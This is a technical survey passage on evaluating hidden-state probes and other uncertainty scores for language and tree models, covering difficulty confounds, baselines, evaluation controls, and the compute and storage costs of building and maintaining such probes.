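In the example, λ is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.5 and the between-question AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99. Any score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of 0.5. With λ = 0.1 and a between-question AUROC of 0.9, such a score has a pooled AUROC of 0.05 + 0.81 = 0.86, although it contains no information about any individual attempt.

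λ is usually much smaller than 0.1. It is zero in the common design with one answer per question, where the AUROC measures only how well the score ranks questions. Sampling more answers doesn't help much if there are many questions, because most pairs still come from different ones. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which tested scores based on token probabilities, 99% of the pairs came from different questions on average. One score, the logit gap, had an AUROC of 0.583 within questions, 0.801 between them and 0.799 overall. With λ at about 0.01, even perfect ranking within questions would have raised the overall figure by only 0.004.

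Bulut tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is right, using 192,315 published solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Each solution's score was the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right, and 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. This score, which uses neither the solution nor the text of the problem, had an AUROC of 0.873. On 64 difficult science questions, each with 256 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it reached 0.917. Published AUROCs for probes on reasoning models range from 0.79 to 0.95, but those studies did not compare the probes with a baseline that uses only the question.

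The score even has a small handicap, because within a problem it always ranks wrong attempts above right ones. If six of ten attempts at a problem are right, each right attempt has five right ones among the other nine, while each wrong attempt has six.

### The same probe within questions

Bulut also reconstructed a 2025 experiment by David, who had reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe applied after four tokens of reasoning. In the reconstruction, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model wrote 256 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems. For the within-question test, Bulut used all the solutions to the 22 problems that had enough of both right and wrong answers. These problems accounted for 94% of the model's failures.

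| Tokens written so far | AUROC, all questions pooled | AUROC within questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the probe matched David's result but could not distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem. The pooled AUROC then fell quickly as the model wrote more. If the probe had been tracking the solution's progress, its performance should have improved. Bulut interprets the early signal as information left over from the prompt, which fades as the model continues writing.

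A probe trained on all problems together may learn difficulty because that is the easiest way to reduce its loss, and so miss a weaker signal about the attempt. To remove differences in difficulty, a follow-up analysis subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training. The within-question AUROC was still only 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32. Probes trained separately on each of the 22 problems detected a strong signal in three, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these three, the wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than the right ones because the model had skipped most of the reasoning. Early information about individual attempts therefore exists, but it is rare and partly visible in the text.

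Bulut's other experiment is weaker evidence. Using an analysis fixed in advance, it tested whether 15 summaries of a model's early activity, such as its entropy and how much its hidden states changed, improve on a baseline. The baseline used the problem's difficulty rating, its topic, simple features of its text and which of two models was answering. On 33 held-out runs from the two small models, adding the summaries raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test can't rule out a fairly large improvement. For a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem with a smaller budget of tokens, the AUROC fell by 0.09, and the interval again included zero.

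Difficulty here means how often a particular model answers the question correctly, so it can differ between models. Predicting it is an achievement, but a question-only probe, such as the one by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, can't predict anything more.

### The model's own output

A signal about an individual answer might also be available in the output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested this with 1,200 logic problems. For each problem, the model was given some premises and a conclusion, and had to answer yes or no to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation.

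Qwen3 0.6B answered yes to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was 50%. But a linear probe on its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on types of proof that were not in the probe's training data. This looks like clear evidence that the hidden states contain information about validity that the model's answers don't reflect.

The margin is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and the model answers yes whenever it is positive. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.1 and 3.6, and two invalid ones have 2.4 and 1.9. The model would answer yes to all four, although a threshold of 3 would separate the valid from the invalid perfectly. In the study, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887, and a threshold of about 2.9, fitted on other types of proof, raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

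| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

(The 8-billion-parameter model's written answers were less accurate partly because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no".)

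Adding four worked examples to the smallest model's prompt helped about as much as fitting the threshold, apparently for the same reason. The average margin moved from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, while the ranking of the problems changed much less.

The output therefore already contained most of the supposedly hidden knowledge. The probe's AUROC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 for the smallest model and by 0.008 for the largest, where the 95% interval for the difference barely excluded zero. Both AUROCs were close to 1 for the largest model, so the probe had little room to improve on the margin.

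Part of the probe's signal was also unrelated to logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still recognised valid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because many of the invalid ones sounded odd. When the invalid conclusion only swapped the roles of the things it mentioned, the AUROC without premises fell to 0.592, while a probe with access to the premises reached 0.915. The probe therefore did reflect the premises, but the overall figure exaggerates how much.

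To remove such clues, the study had the same model check where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. Every wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path, so the position alone didn't reveal whether it was correct. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is the study's best evidence for information that doesn't reach the output, but it comes from a very small model on a task the model could only partly do.

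In earlier work, probes beat their baselines by larger margins, but the baselines were weaker. For example, Orgad and colleagues' probes far outperformed the lowest token logit in the answer on pronoun questions. These questions have two candidate answers, so the difference between the candidates' logits would have been a fairer baseline.

### The visible answer

In another test, the models had to write a conclusion instead of judging one. Villuri and colleagues compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. When the labels came from keyword matching, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 on new types of proof, and the probe had 0.856. When two language models judged the answers instead, the classifier reached 0.947 for Qwen3 4B and the probe 0.818. Adding the hidden states to the ten features did not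 improve the results.

The models in this test failed visibly, by writing fragments and unfinished conclusions. Only 5.5% of the answers were right under the stricter labels. The result shows that a probe's success in free generation can have a trivial explanation, but not that it usually does. The same ten features would probably do badly on short factual questions, where a wrong answer, such as the wrong capital city, looks much like the right one.

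A classifier trained on the text can predict correctness better than simple features such as length. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only the question and the visible response. It ranked right responses above wrong ones to the same question with an AUROC of 0.726, close to its 0.742 over all questions. Length alone had an AUROC of about 0.57. Most of the signal remained when the question was hidden, so the classifier relied mainly on the answers.

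When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question, accuracy improved. The question's difficulty can't explain the improvement, because it was the same for every answer. The text of the answers might explain it, though, and a language model that reads them can also draw on its own knowledge of the subject. That would fit Srey and colleagues' finding that a second model's hidden states were about as useful as those of the model that wrote the text.

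### A signal within questions

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested both difficulty and the visible text. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The task was to decide from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The earlier result, an AUROC of 0.758 after 48 tokens of reasoning, came from a test in which the model's confidence in its tokens scored only 0.515.

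A harder test used a second set of 1,164 questions and added six facts about each question, such as the length of the required proof, to the token-confidence baseline. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 for hidden states. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to +0.109, which includes zero. The baseline was somewhat too strong because one of the six facts was the correct answer, which nobody would have in practice.

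The probe did better when comparing answers to the same question. It gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The intervals for two further tests, on school mathematics problems and on another version of the model, included chance.

| Test | Pairs | Right answer scored higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, held-out questions | 73 | 74% | 64% to 83% |
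| Logic, all questions | 237 | 71% | 65% to 77% |
| School mathematics | 253 | 53% | 45% to 61% |
| Logic, another version of the model | 102 | 57% | 46% to 67% |

On the logic task, the probe detected more than difficulty, but not clearly more than the text itself revealed. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens chose the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs and 76% of the 237. DeBERTa, a small language model trained to do the same, did about as well as the probe.

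The probe may also have detected how early the model answered rather than whether the answer was wrong. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the model stated the wrong answer sooner than the right one. The probe succeeded in 76% of these pairs and in only 52% of the others. An early answer is a reasonable warning sign on this task but might not be elsewhere. On the mathematics problems, for example, wrong answers came only slightly sooner than right ones.

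### Probes on reasoning traces

Bulut's negative results cover only the early part of a solution (the first 512 tokens for the reconstructed probe, and up to 2,048 for the summaries of early activity). Probes may do better later. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Bulut cites, reports AUROCs above 0.9 for probes that read the hidden states just after a model writes an intermediate answer. One solution can contain both right and wrong intermediate answers, so the question's difficulty probably doesn't fully explain this result. Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-question test would shrink it substantially, but hasn't tested this. Reading the text would also be a strong alternative to the probe at these points, because the answer is already visible.

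In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared probes on long solutions with a text baseline. They used hard mathematics problems and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their baseline used boosted trees with eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked. Before the test, they decided to count a probe as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline by 0.05.

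At the end of the solution, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the text-feature baseline. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05 AUROC. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the baseline, so the hidden states seem to add some information, though not much for a method that needs access to the model.

They also sampled new continuations from many points in each wrong solution to see whether the model could still have reached the right answer. In some solutions, a single step ended nearly all chance of success. The 8-billion-parameter model's probe gave 81% of these solutions at least an even chance of being right, compared with only 47% of the solutions that the model could still have rescued at every point tested. A probe can therefore be least useful when the model has made a decisive mistake and continued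 as before.

No individual probe found the decisive step more accurately than a rule based only on the solution's length. The step usually came late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger, so always guessing a late step worked fairly well. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes did beat it under one of two training settings, so the hidden states may contain some information about the step. The test also put the probes at a disadvantage, because labels based on 4 to 16 continuations per point are noisy, and in about half of the solutions the hidden state meant to represent the last step came from an earlier one.

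Experiments that replace hidden states provide evidence that these states contain more than the visible answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters solve problems step by step and saved the hidden states. They then asked for a direct answer without steps, replaced one hidden state in that run with a saved one, and checked whether the answer was right. Some saved states produced the right answer even when the original solution had ended in a wrong one.

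A linear probe could predict which states would do this, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B over 25 tasks. These figures are weak evidence about uncertainty estimation because the probe predicts the effect of a transplanted state, not whether the model's own answer is right. They also pool states from different questions, and some questions are easier to rescue than others.

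Llama's accuracy on direct answers rose from 46% to 85% when the researchers combined each question's successful and unsuccessful states into one direction and pointed the model's hidden state along it. Working step by step reached only 69%. But the researchers needed the correct answer to each question to know which states were successful, and each attempt with a different state gave the model another chance to get it right. Averaging the directions over a task, which would have made them usable on new questions, left the accuracy at 46%. The experiment shows that changing the hidden state can often produce the right answer, but it doesn't provide a way to recognise that answer without already knowing it.

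### Baselines based on the prompt and on entropy

Some probes clearly predict whether an answer is right better than features of the question do. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared a probe of the hidden state just before the model began its answer with the strongest of four baselines. The baselines used the words in the question, simple numerical features such as its length, and, where available, its subject and expected difficulty. The table shows the probe's accuracy gain over the best baseline, in percentage points, on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. PopQA contains questions about both famous and obscure things.

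| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.8 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, without refusals | 20.8 | 17.7 |

Llama refused to answer 63% of the PopQA questions and Kazei counted refusals as wrong, so a probe could have scored well by predicting refusals. The last row shows that most of the gain remained without them. Size doesn't explain the difference between the models, since Qwen3 4B is larger than the Llama model. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from Llama's training, which included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had confidently answered wrongly.

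This is good evidence that hidden states can be a better guide than simple features of the question to which facts a model knows. However, the probe uses only the state before the answer, so it still detects a form of difficulty. A stronger predictor that uses only the question might also close some of the gap, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' embedding-based assessor did on trivia.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared a probe with a baseline that is harder to beat. They wrote physics problems with an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy, and varied that detail. For half of the problems, this reduced the probability that Qwen2.5 7B gave the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65. They trained the probe to predict which problems were sensitive in this way. A model can become less confident and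 still be right, so sensitivity isn't the same as error, but the comparison raises the same issue.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.760, well above the 0.651 of the usual baseline, a classifier based on the words in the prompt. A classifier trained on the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which needs only the output probabilities, reached 0.727. With 135 groups of problems, the 95% interval for the difference between the probe and the entropy classifier ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the hidden states might be considerably better than entropy or slightly worse.

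### What a convincing study needs

Each of these studies tests only some of the rival explanations. They also mostly use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about the largest models, which may represent correctness differently. A convincing study would combine the following controls.

When a dataset has several answers per question, researchers should report the within-question AUROC separately, along with the number of pairs used to compute it. All answers to a question should go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a probe can memorise which questions the model gets right. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) follows this design for diffusion language models, which don't write text strictly from left to right. It subtracts each problem's average activations and keeps all attempts at a problem together.

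A probe should be compared with strong baselines trained on the same labels, including separate classifiers on the question, the visible answer and the output probabilities. If there are only a few possible answers, the output baseline should use the margins between them. A good baseline for difficulty is a second probe that reads only the model's internal state at the end of the question. In the looped-model study, the first 48 tokens of reasoning improved the AUROC by 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089) over a baseline that included such a state.

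How much hidden states appear to add to all the baselines together can depend on how the features are compressed. Earlier versions of the looped-model study compressed 24,576 hidden-state coordinates and a handful of surface features into one smaller set of numbers. The surface features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so they had almost no effect on the combined probe. Compressing only the hidden states fixed this.

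Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to separate what a representation contains from what a probe can learn by itself. Researchers train the same probe on arbitrary labels and see how well it does. If it also succeeds on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence of what the hidden states contain. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, picking a finished answer at random would select a best one 28% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels did so 33% to 42% of the time, for reasons the study could not explain. One probe trained on the real labels reached 40%, only six points above its own control. Mishra and colleagues tested their probe on areas of physics that were absent from its training data, and its AUROC of 0.750 was statistically indistinguishable from the results with shuffled labels.

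Choosing a probe's layer by its score on the test data can inflate the reported result. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* picks the layer with the highest AUROC and reports that AUROC, and Mishra and colleagues also report the best of 28 layers. Villuri and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the layer within the training data each time.

To compare a probe with a baseline, it is better to score both on the same resampled questions and compute an interval for the difference than to compute a separate interval for each. Within-question tests need many pairs, and questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong provide none. The 73 pairs in the looped-model study gave an interval of about ±10 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 1,800 pairs if the pairs were independent.

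## What does it cost to design, tune and run these methods?

An internal signal usually takes little extra computation at prediction time, because the model computes it anyway. Most of the work is in setup and maintenance. A team first has to collect labelled examples, choose a design and sometimes retrain the model. Whenever the model or the data change, the team has to check whether the uncertainty score still works and perhaps refit it.

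Random forests are the easiest case, because measuring the spread of the trees' predictions requires no extra labels, settings or runs. Some other uncertainty scores for forests have a setting to tune, such as the threshold above which a leaf's variance counts as high.

### Boosted trees

IBUG works with an ordinary boosted model, but each prediction takes a lot of computation. In every tree, IBUG goes through all the training examples in the leaf that the new input reaches, so its running time grows with the number of trees times the number of examples per leaf. Suppose a model has 2,000 trees, each seven splits deep, and the leaves that the input reaches hold 500 training examples on average. The model's own prediction takes 14,000 comparisons, and IBUG then makes a million updates to the training examples' affinities.

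Brophy and Lowd timed four methods on their 22 datasets, using an ordinary processor. The table gives the geometric means.

| Method | Training and tuning | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| NGBoost | 4.4 minutes | 0.585 ms |
| PGBM | 12.1 hours | 18.5 ms |
| CatBoost's method | 6.4 hours | 0.013 ms |
| IBUG | 6.6 hours | 15.9 ms |

NGBoost's training time is short partly because its tuning covered only the number of trees. Tuning for the other methods also covered settings such as the learning rate.

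IBUG's prediction times vary widely around their average. A prediction took about 1 ms on some of the small datasets, 603 ms on the 515,345 songs and 719 ms on a set of 287,999 wave-energy converters. At 719 ms each, a million predictions would take more than eight days on one machine, though the work is easy to split between several.

IBUG can be sped up by counting shared leaves in only some of the trees, while still using all of them for the prediction itself. On six datasets, counting only in the earliest trees made it roughly 10 to 100 times faster, and the quality of its distributions often stayed about the same until only 1–5% of the trees were used. The choice of trees matters because the earliest ones make the largest corrections and the last ones only fine-tune the result. Quality levelled off at about 10% of the trees when they were chosen at random, but IBUG often needed all the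 trees to reach its best quality when it started from the last ones.

IBUG also has to choose k, the number of neighbours, and Brophy and Lowd tried 17 values from 3 to 701. The counts of shared leaves don't depend on k, so they count once per validation example, sort the training examples by affinity, and take the first 3, 5, 7 and so on from the same list. If counting takes nearly all the time, 1,000 validation examples at 15.9 ms each take 16 seconds, instead of four and a half minutes with a recount for every k. At 603 ms each, they take ten minutes instead of almost three hours.

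The method also uses memory, because it must store the training targets and record which leaf each training example reached in each tree. A tree seven splits deep has at most 128 leaves, so one byte per example per tree is enough for the record. With 500,000 examples, the record takes 1 GB for 2,000 trees, or 50 MB for only the first 100.

### Distance methods

DUQ, SNGP and DDU make predictions quickly but are slow to train. Postels and colleagues timed them on CIFAR-10 images, using a 50-layer residual network and a single V100, an older Nvidia graphics processor.

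| Method | Training, per image | Prediction, per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 1.14 ms | 0.36 ms |
| Dropout, ten passes | 1.13 ms | 5.17 ms |
| DUQ | 3.68 ms | 0.35 ms |
| SNGP | 2.47 ms | 0.44 ms |
| DDU | 2.26 ms | 0.49 ms |
| MIR | 1.34 ms | 0.55 ms |

An ensemble of ten ordinary networks would take about 11.4 ms per image to train and 3.6 ms to run, if each member takes as long as the network in the first row.

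These times don't include the search for a good strength of the constraint on the hidden states. A team has to train another network for each value it tries, and the study tested 11 values for SNGP and DDU on handwritten digits. If a team tried 11 values on CIFAR-10, with 400 passes through the 50,000 training images per run, each run would take almost 14 hours at SNGP's speed and the whole search more than six days. SNGP saves 4.73 ms per prediction compared with dropout, so the team would have to make more than 100 million predictions to save as much time as the search took.

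Stronger regularisation may not improve the score either. Postels and colleagues varied its strength for DUQ, SNGP, DDU and MIR, training on upright digits and testing on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. Only MIR clearly got better at separating right predictions from wrong ones as regularisation increased (rank correlation 0.96). DUQ tended to get worse (−0.83), and the correlations for SNGP and DDU were weaker, with absolute values of 0.61 and 0.43.

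It is also unclear what to tune the constraint's strength on. The study chose the value with the lowest validation loss, which measures how well a network predicts familiar images, but the constraint is meant to help with unfamiliar ones. For DUQ, the chosen penalty was zero on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. This removes DUQ's protection against feature collapse, so the study's main DUQ results apparently come from a version without it. Tuning the penalty for its intended purpose would require examples of unfamiliar inputs, which a team may not have.

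DUQ's training did not converge on CIFAR-100, which Postels and colleagues attribute to noisy class centres. A batch of 128 images has about 13 per class when there are ten classes but only one or two when there are 100, so a few unusual images can move a centre a long way. Other methods were also hard to scale up. DCU's first stage of training requires very large batches. PostNet was unstable unless its hidden states had ten or fewer coordinates, a limit that already hurt its accuracy on CIFAR-100.

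Fitting DDU's density takes one pass over the training images, which for CIFAR-10 takes less than half a minute at these speeds. But DDU stores a covariance matrix for every class. With 2,048 coordinates and four bytes per number, each matrix takes 17 MB, so the 1,000 classes of ImageNet take 17 GB. A Mahalanobis distance that uses one covariance matrix for all classes needs only 17 MB to store it.

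### Storing hidden states for a probe

A linear probe adds almost nothing to the running time of a language model. Scoring a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates takes 4,096 multiplications, while a model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion to process one token. Storage is the larger problem, because a team usually saves the hidden states so it can try different probes without running the model again.

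At two bytes per number, one state of 4,096 numbers takes 8 KB. An answer of 500 tokens from a model with 32 layers has 16,000 such states, or 131 MB. The total depends heavily on which of them the team keeps:

| States kept | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one token | 8 KB | 82 MB |
| 32 layers, averaged over tokens | 262 KB | 2.6 GB |
| 32 layers, five token positions | 1.3 MB | 13 GB |
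| One layer, all 500 tokens | 4.1 MB | 41 GB |
| 32 layers, all 500 tokens | 131 MB | 1.3 TB |

Activations from five token positions in every layer are enough for a broad search and fit on a laptop. If the team later wants activations from another position, it can run the model over the saved text. This is faster than generating the answers again because the model can process all the saved tokens in parallel.

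*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) recommends saving the states to disk if the probe reads a single layer. The team's probes, built at Google DeepMind, detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than uncertainty, but the engineering is much the same. With the states on disk, the team could train probes on a small machine instead of one large enough to run Gemini. They note that another group, whose probes read many layers, advises regenerating the states during training because the storage grows with the number of layers.

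Very long inputs require much more memory and computation. Some of Google's prompts had about a million tokens, and at 8 KB per state, storing the states from a single layer for one such prompt takes 8 GB. With prompts this long, the training data didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to keep moving it in and out. Training on long prompts took 22 times as much computation as training on short ones.

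### Choosing a layer without inflating the result

Each probe is quick to fit, but a search over settings can require thousands of fits. Trying 32 layers, five token positions and five regularisation strengths gives 800 combinations. Five-fold cross-validation trains a probe five times for each combination, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, which makes 4,000 fits. At one second per fit, the search takes a little over an hour. Labels probably cost more than the computing, although the first 128 to 256 brought most of the benefit in Srey and colleagues' tests on short answers.

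If a team chooses the best probe by its test score and then reports that score, the result will tend to be too high. Suppose probes on all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.70, and the test set has 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.04. If the 32 errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC would average about 0.78. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar states, but trying several positions and penalties increases it.

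Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole search inside each training set:

1. Divide the questions into five groups, keeping all answers to a question together.
2. Set one group aside, and run the full search on the other four, with its own cross-validation.
3. Train a probe on those four groups with the winning layer, position and penalty.
4. Score the group set aside, once.
5. Repeat this for the other four groups and average the five scores.

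No answer influences the choice of the probe that scores it, so the average is a fair estimate of how well the procedure works. If the five searches choose different layers, that is a sign the choice is unstable. The team then runs the search once more on all the data to get the probe it will use. The whole procedure takes about 24,000 fits, or almost seven hours at one second each. A single test set that the team uses only once takes much less computation, but it leaves fewer examples for training and gives a noisier estimate.

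More elaborate probes have more to search over. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by a median of only 0.003 compared with a typical starting point. Changing the design mattered far more. The best design had a loss of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for a simple average of linear scores.

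They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate and test about 2,500 designs. The best was much better than the attention probe the search started from, but statistically indistinguishable from the best design the researchers had worked out themselves. They also say that building and debugging the environment for the search took a lot of extra work.

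### Long inputs

Training a probe on short inputs takes little compute, but the probe can fail on long ones. The table shows how Kramár and colleagues' probes performed on short and long prompts. All but the last were trained only on short prompts.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Harmful requests missed, short | Harmful requests missed, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
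| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest score | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, with long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging the token scores fails because it dilutes the signal. A harmful request of 50 tokens makes up only 0.005% of the average over a million-token prompt. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 63% for one of a million. One version of the highest-score probe flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

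Averaging over windows of ten tokens and then taking the highest average performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts, without the 22-fold training cost. Probes for errors in long answers also risk either diluting a local signal or accumulating false alarms, but it is uncertain whether the same window would suit them.

An attention probe can also keep up with a model as it writes. For each new token, the probe computes a relevance s and a value v, and its output is the average of the values weighted by e^s. It doesn't have to go back over the earlier tokens, because two running sums are enough:

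N ← N + e^s · v

D ← D + e^s

The current output is N/D, so the work per token stays the same however long the text becomes.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A cheap probe doesn't have to decide every case. Kramár and colleagues combined theirs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they prompted to classify the same requests. The combination uses two thresholds. Below the lower one, the system accepts the prompt, and above the upper one it flags it. Only prompts in between go to the language model. If f is the share of prompts in between, the average cost per prompt is

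cost of the probe + f · cost of the language model

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, so nearly all of the combined cost depends on f, the fraction of prompts passed on to the language model. The probe alone had a weighted error rate of 2.64% and Flash alone 2.04%, with false alarms on ordinary prompts weighted most heavily. The combination made fewer errors than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives f as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The smaller figure fits the reported saving better, since passing on 8% of typical prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as passing on all of them.

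The advantage over Flash is uncertain because the error bars are wide and overlap. The researchers also picked the best point on a curve of test results. They consider this harmless because they varied only one setting, but it probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is.

The same arrangement could work with a correctness probe. A system could return answers with high probe scores, withhold those with very low scores, and send the rest to a stronger model. The fewer answers it sent on, the more it would save, but the probe would have to rank answers well enough that the system returned few wrong ones and withheld few correct ones.

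### Cheaper and dearer alternatives

For a language model, entropy and other scores based on token probabilities are among the easiest methods to set up and run. The model already computes the probabilities, so a team doesn't have to store internal states or train a probe. It needs labelled answers only to set a threshold and test the score. Asking the model to state its confidence adds a few tokens per answer, or more if the prompt asks it to argue both sides first.

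Sampling takes little work to design but a lot of computation per question. A semantic entropy score based on five answers requires generating four more than the user asked for. Checking whether the answers in each of the ten possible pairs imply each other then takes up to 20 runs of a second model, usually a small one. The answers can be generated at the same time, so the user may not wait much longer, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

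Whether a probe is cheaper than sampling therefore depends on how many questions it will score. Suppose an answer costs 0.1 cents to generate and a team spends $100 on labels, about what Shelmanov and colleagues paid for one model. Sampling four extra answers costs 0.4 cents per question, so the labels pay for themselves after 25,000 questions. If an engineer also spends two days on the probe at $1,000 a day, the break-even point rises to 525,000 questions. A busy service would reach that number quickly, but sampling would be cheaper for a research group that checks a few thousand answers.

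The comparison with entropy is less favourable to probes, because a probe saves no compute over entropy when it runs. Better scores would have to justify the work of designing one. In Srey and colleagues' test on long answers, the scores of probes trained on short answers did not clearly justify that work.

### Software and serving

Implementing a method can take longer than running it. Hofman and colleagues complain that code for uncertainty methods is scattered across research repositories with inconsistent interfaces and undocumented settings. Their Python library, *probly*, adds uncertainty methods to existing models built with PyTorch, scikit-learn or Flax. It includes ensembles, dropout, DUQ, SNGP, DDU and conformal prediction, along with standard tests.

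Several other libraries offer some of the same tools. Torch-Uncertainty and Lightning UQ Box collect methods for neural networks, MAPIE and crepes provide conformal prediction, and netcal specialises in calibration. Hofman and colleagues say that most existing libraries require users to build or train the model inside the library, whereas *probly* doesn't change the training code. For tree models, Brophy and Lowd have published IBUG code that works with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

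*probly*'s paper describes two methods for scoring language models, semantic entropy and spectral entropy, and both compare several sampled answers. A correctness probe, however, needs little special software. Hugging Face's Transformers library can return a model's hidden states, and scikit-learn can fit the logistic regression.

Getting the states out of a system that serves many users is harder. Its software typically returns text and, on request, token probabilities, so a team may have to modify it. The best place to compute the probe's score is on the same processor as the model, because then only the score has to be moved. For an answer of 500 tokens, one four-byte score per token takes 2 KB, while the states of all 32 layers take 131 MB.

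Signals based on attention can be even more awkward to use. A model with 1,024 attention heads that writes 500 tokens, each attending to 1,000 earlier ones on average, computes about 500 million attention weights, or about 1 GB at two bytes each. Fast implementations of attention are fast partly because they don't store these weights, so computing lookback ratios may mean switching to a slower implementation or writing a special one.

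The score also needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues originally gave a missed harmful request one fiftieth of the weight of a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, then raised it to one tenth because the probes were missing too many. For the design they selected, this cut the share of short harmful requests missed from 16.7% to 8.6%, while false alarms on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%.

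### Upkeep

A probe's weights are fitted to one version of one model. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, changes its hidden states. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, also changes them, though usually by less. Suppose an update lowers a probe's weighted sum by 0.5 for every answer. An answer with a sum of 1.1 and an estimated 75% chance of being correct would drop to a sum of 0.6 and an estimate of 65%. The ranking of answers is unchanged, so a new threshold or calibration function is enough. If the update changes which directions separate right answers from wrong ones, the team has to train a new probe.

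Output scores can also shift after an update, but they have no learned weights to refit. After each retraining, DDU needs new densities and IBUG needs a new record of leaves, and both may need new settings.

To check a probe after a model update, a team should keep questions with reference answers rather than graded answers, because the new model will answer some questions differently and the old grades will no longer apply. A check with 100 right and 100 wrong answers would detect a drop in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.60, but it could easily miss a drop of 0.03, which is smaller than the measurement's standard error.

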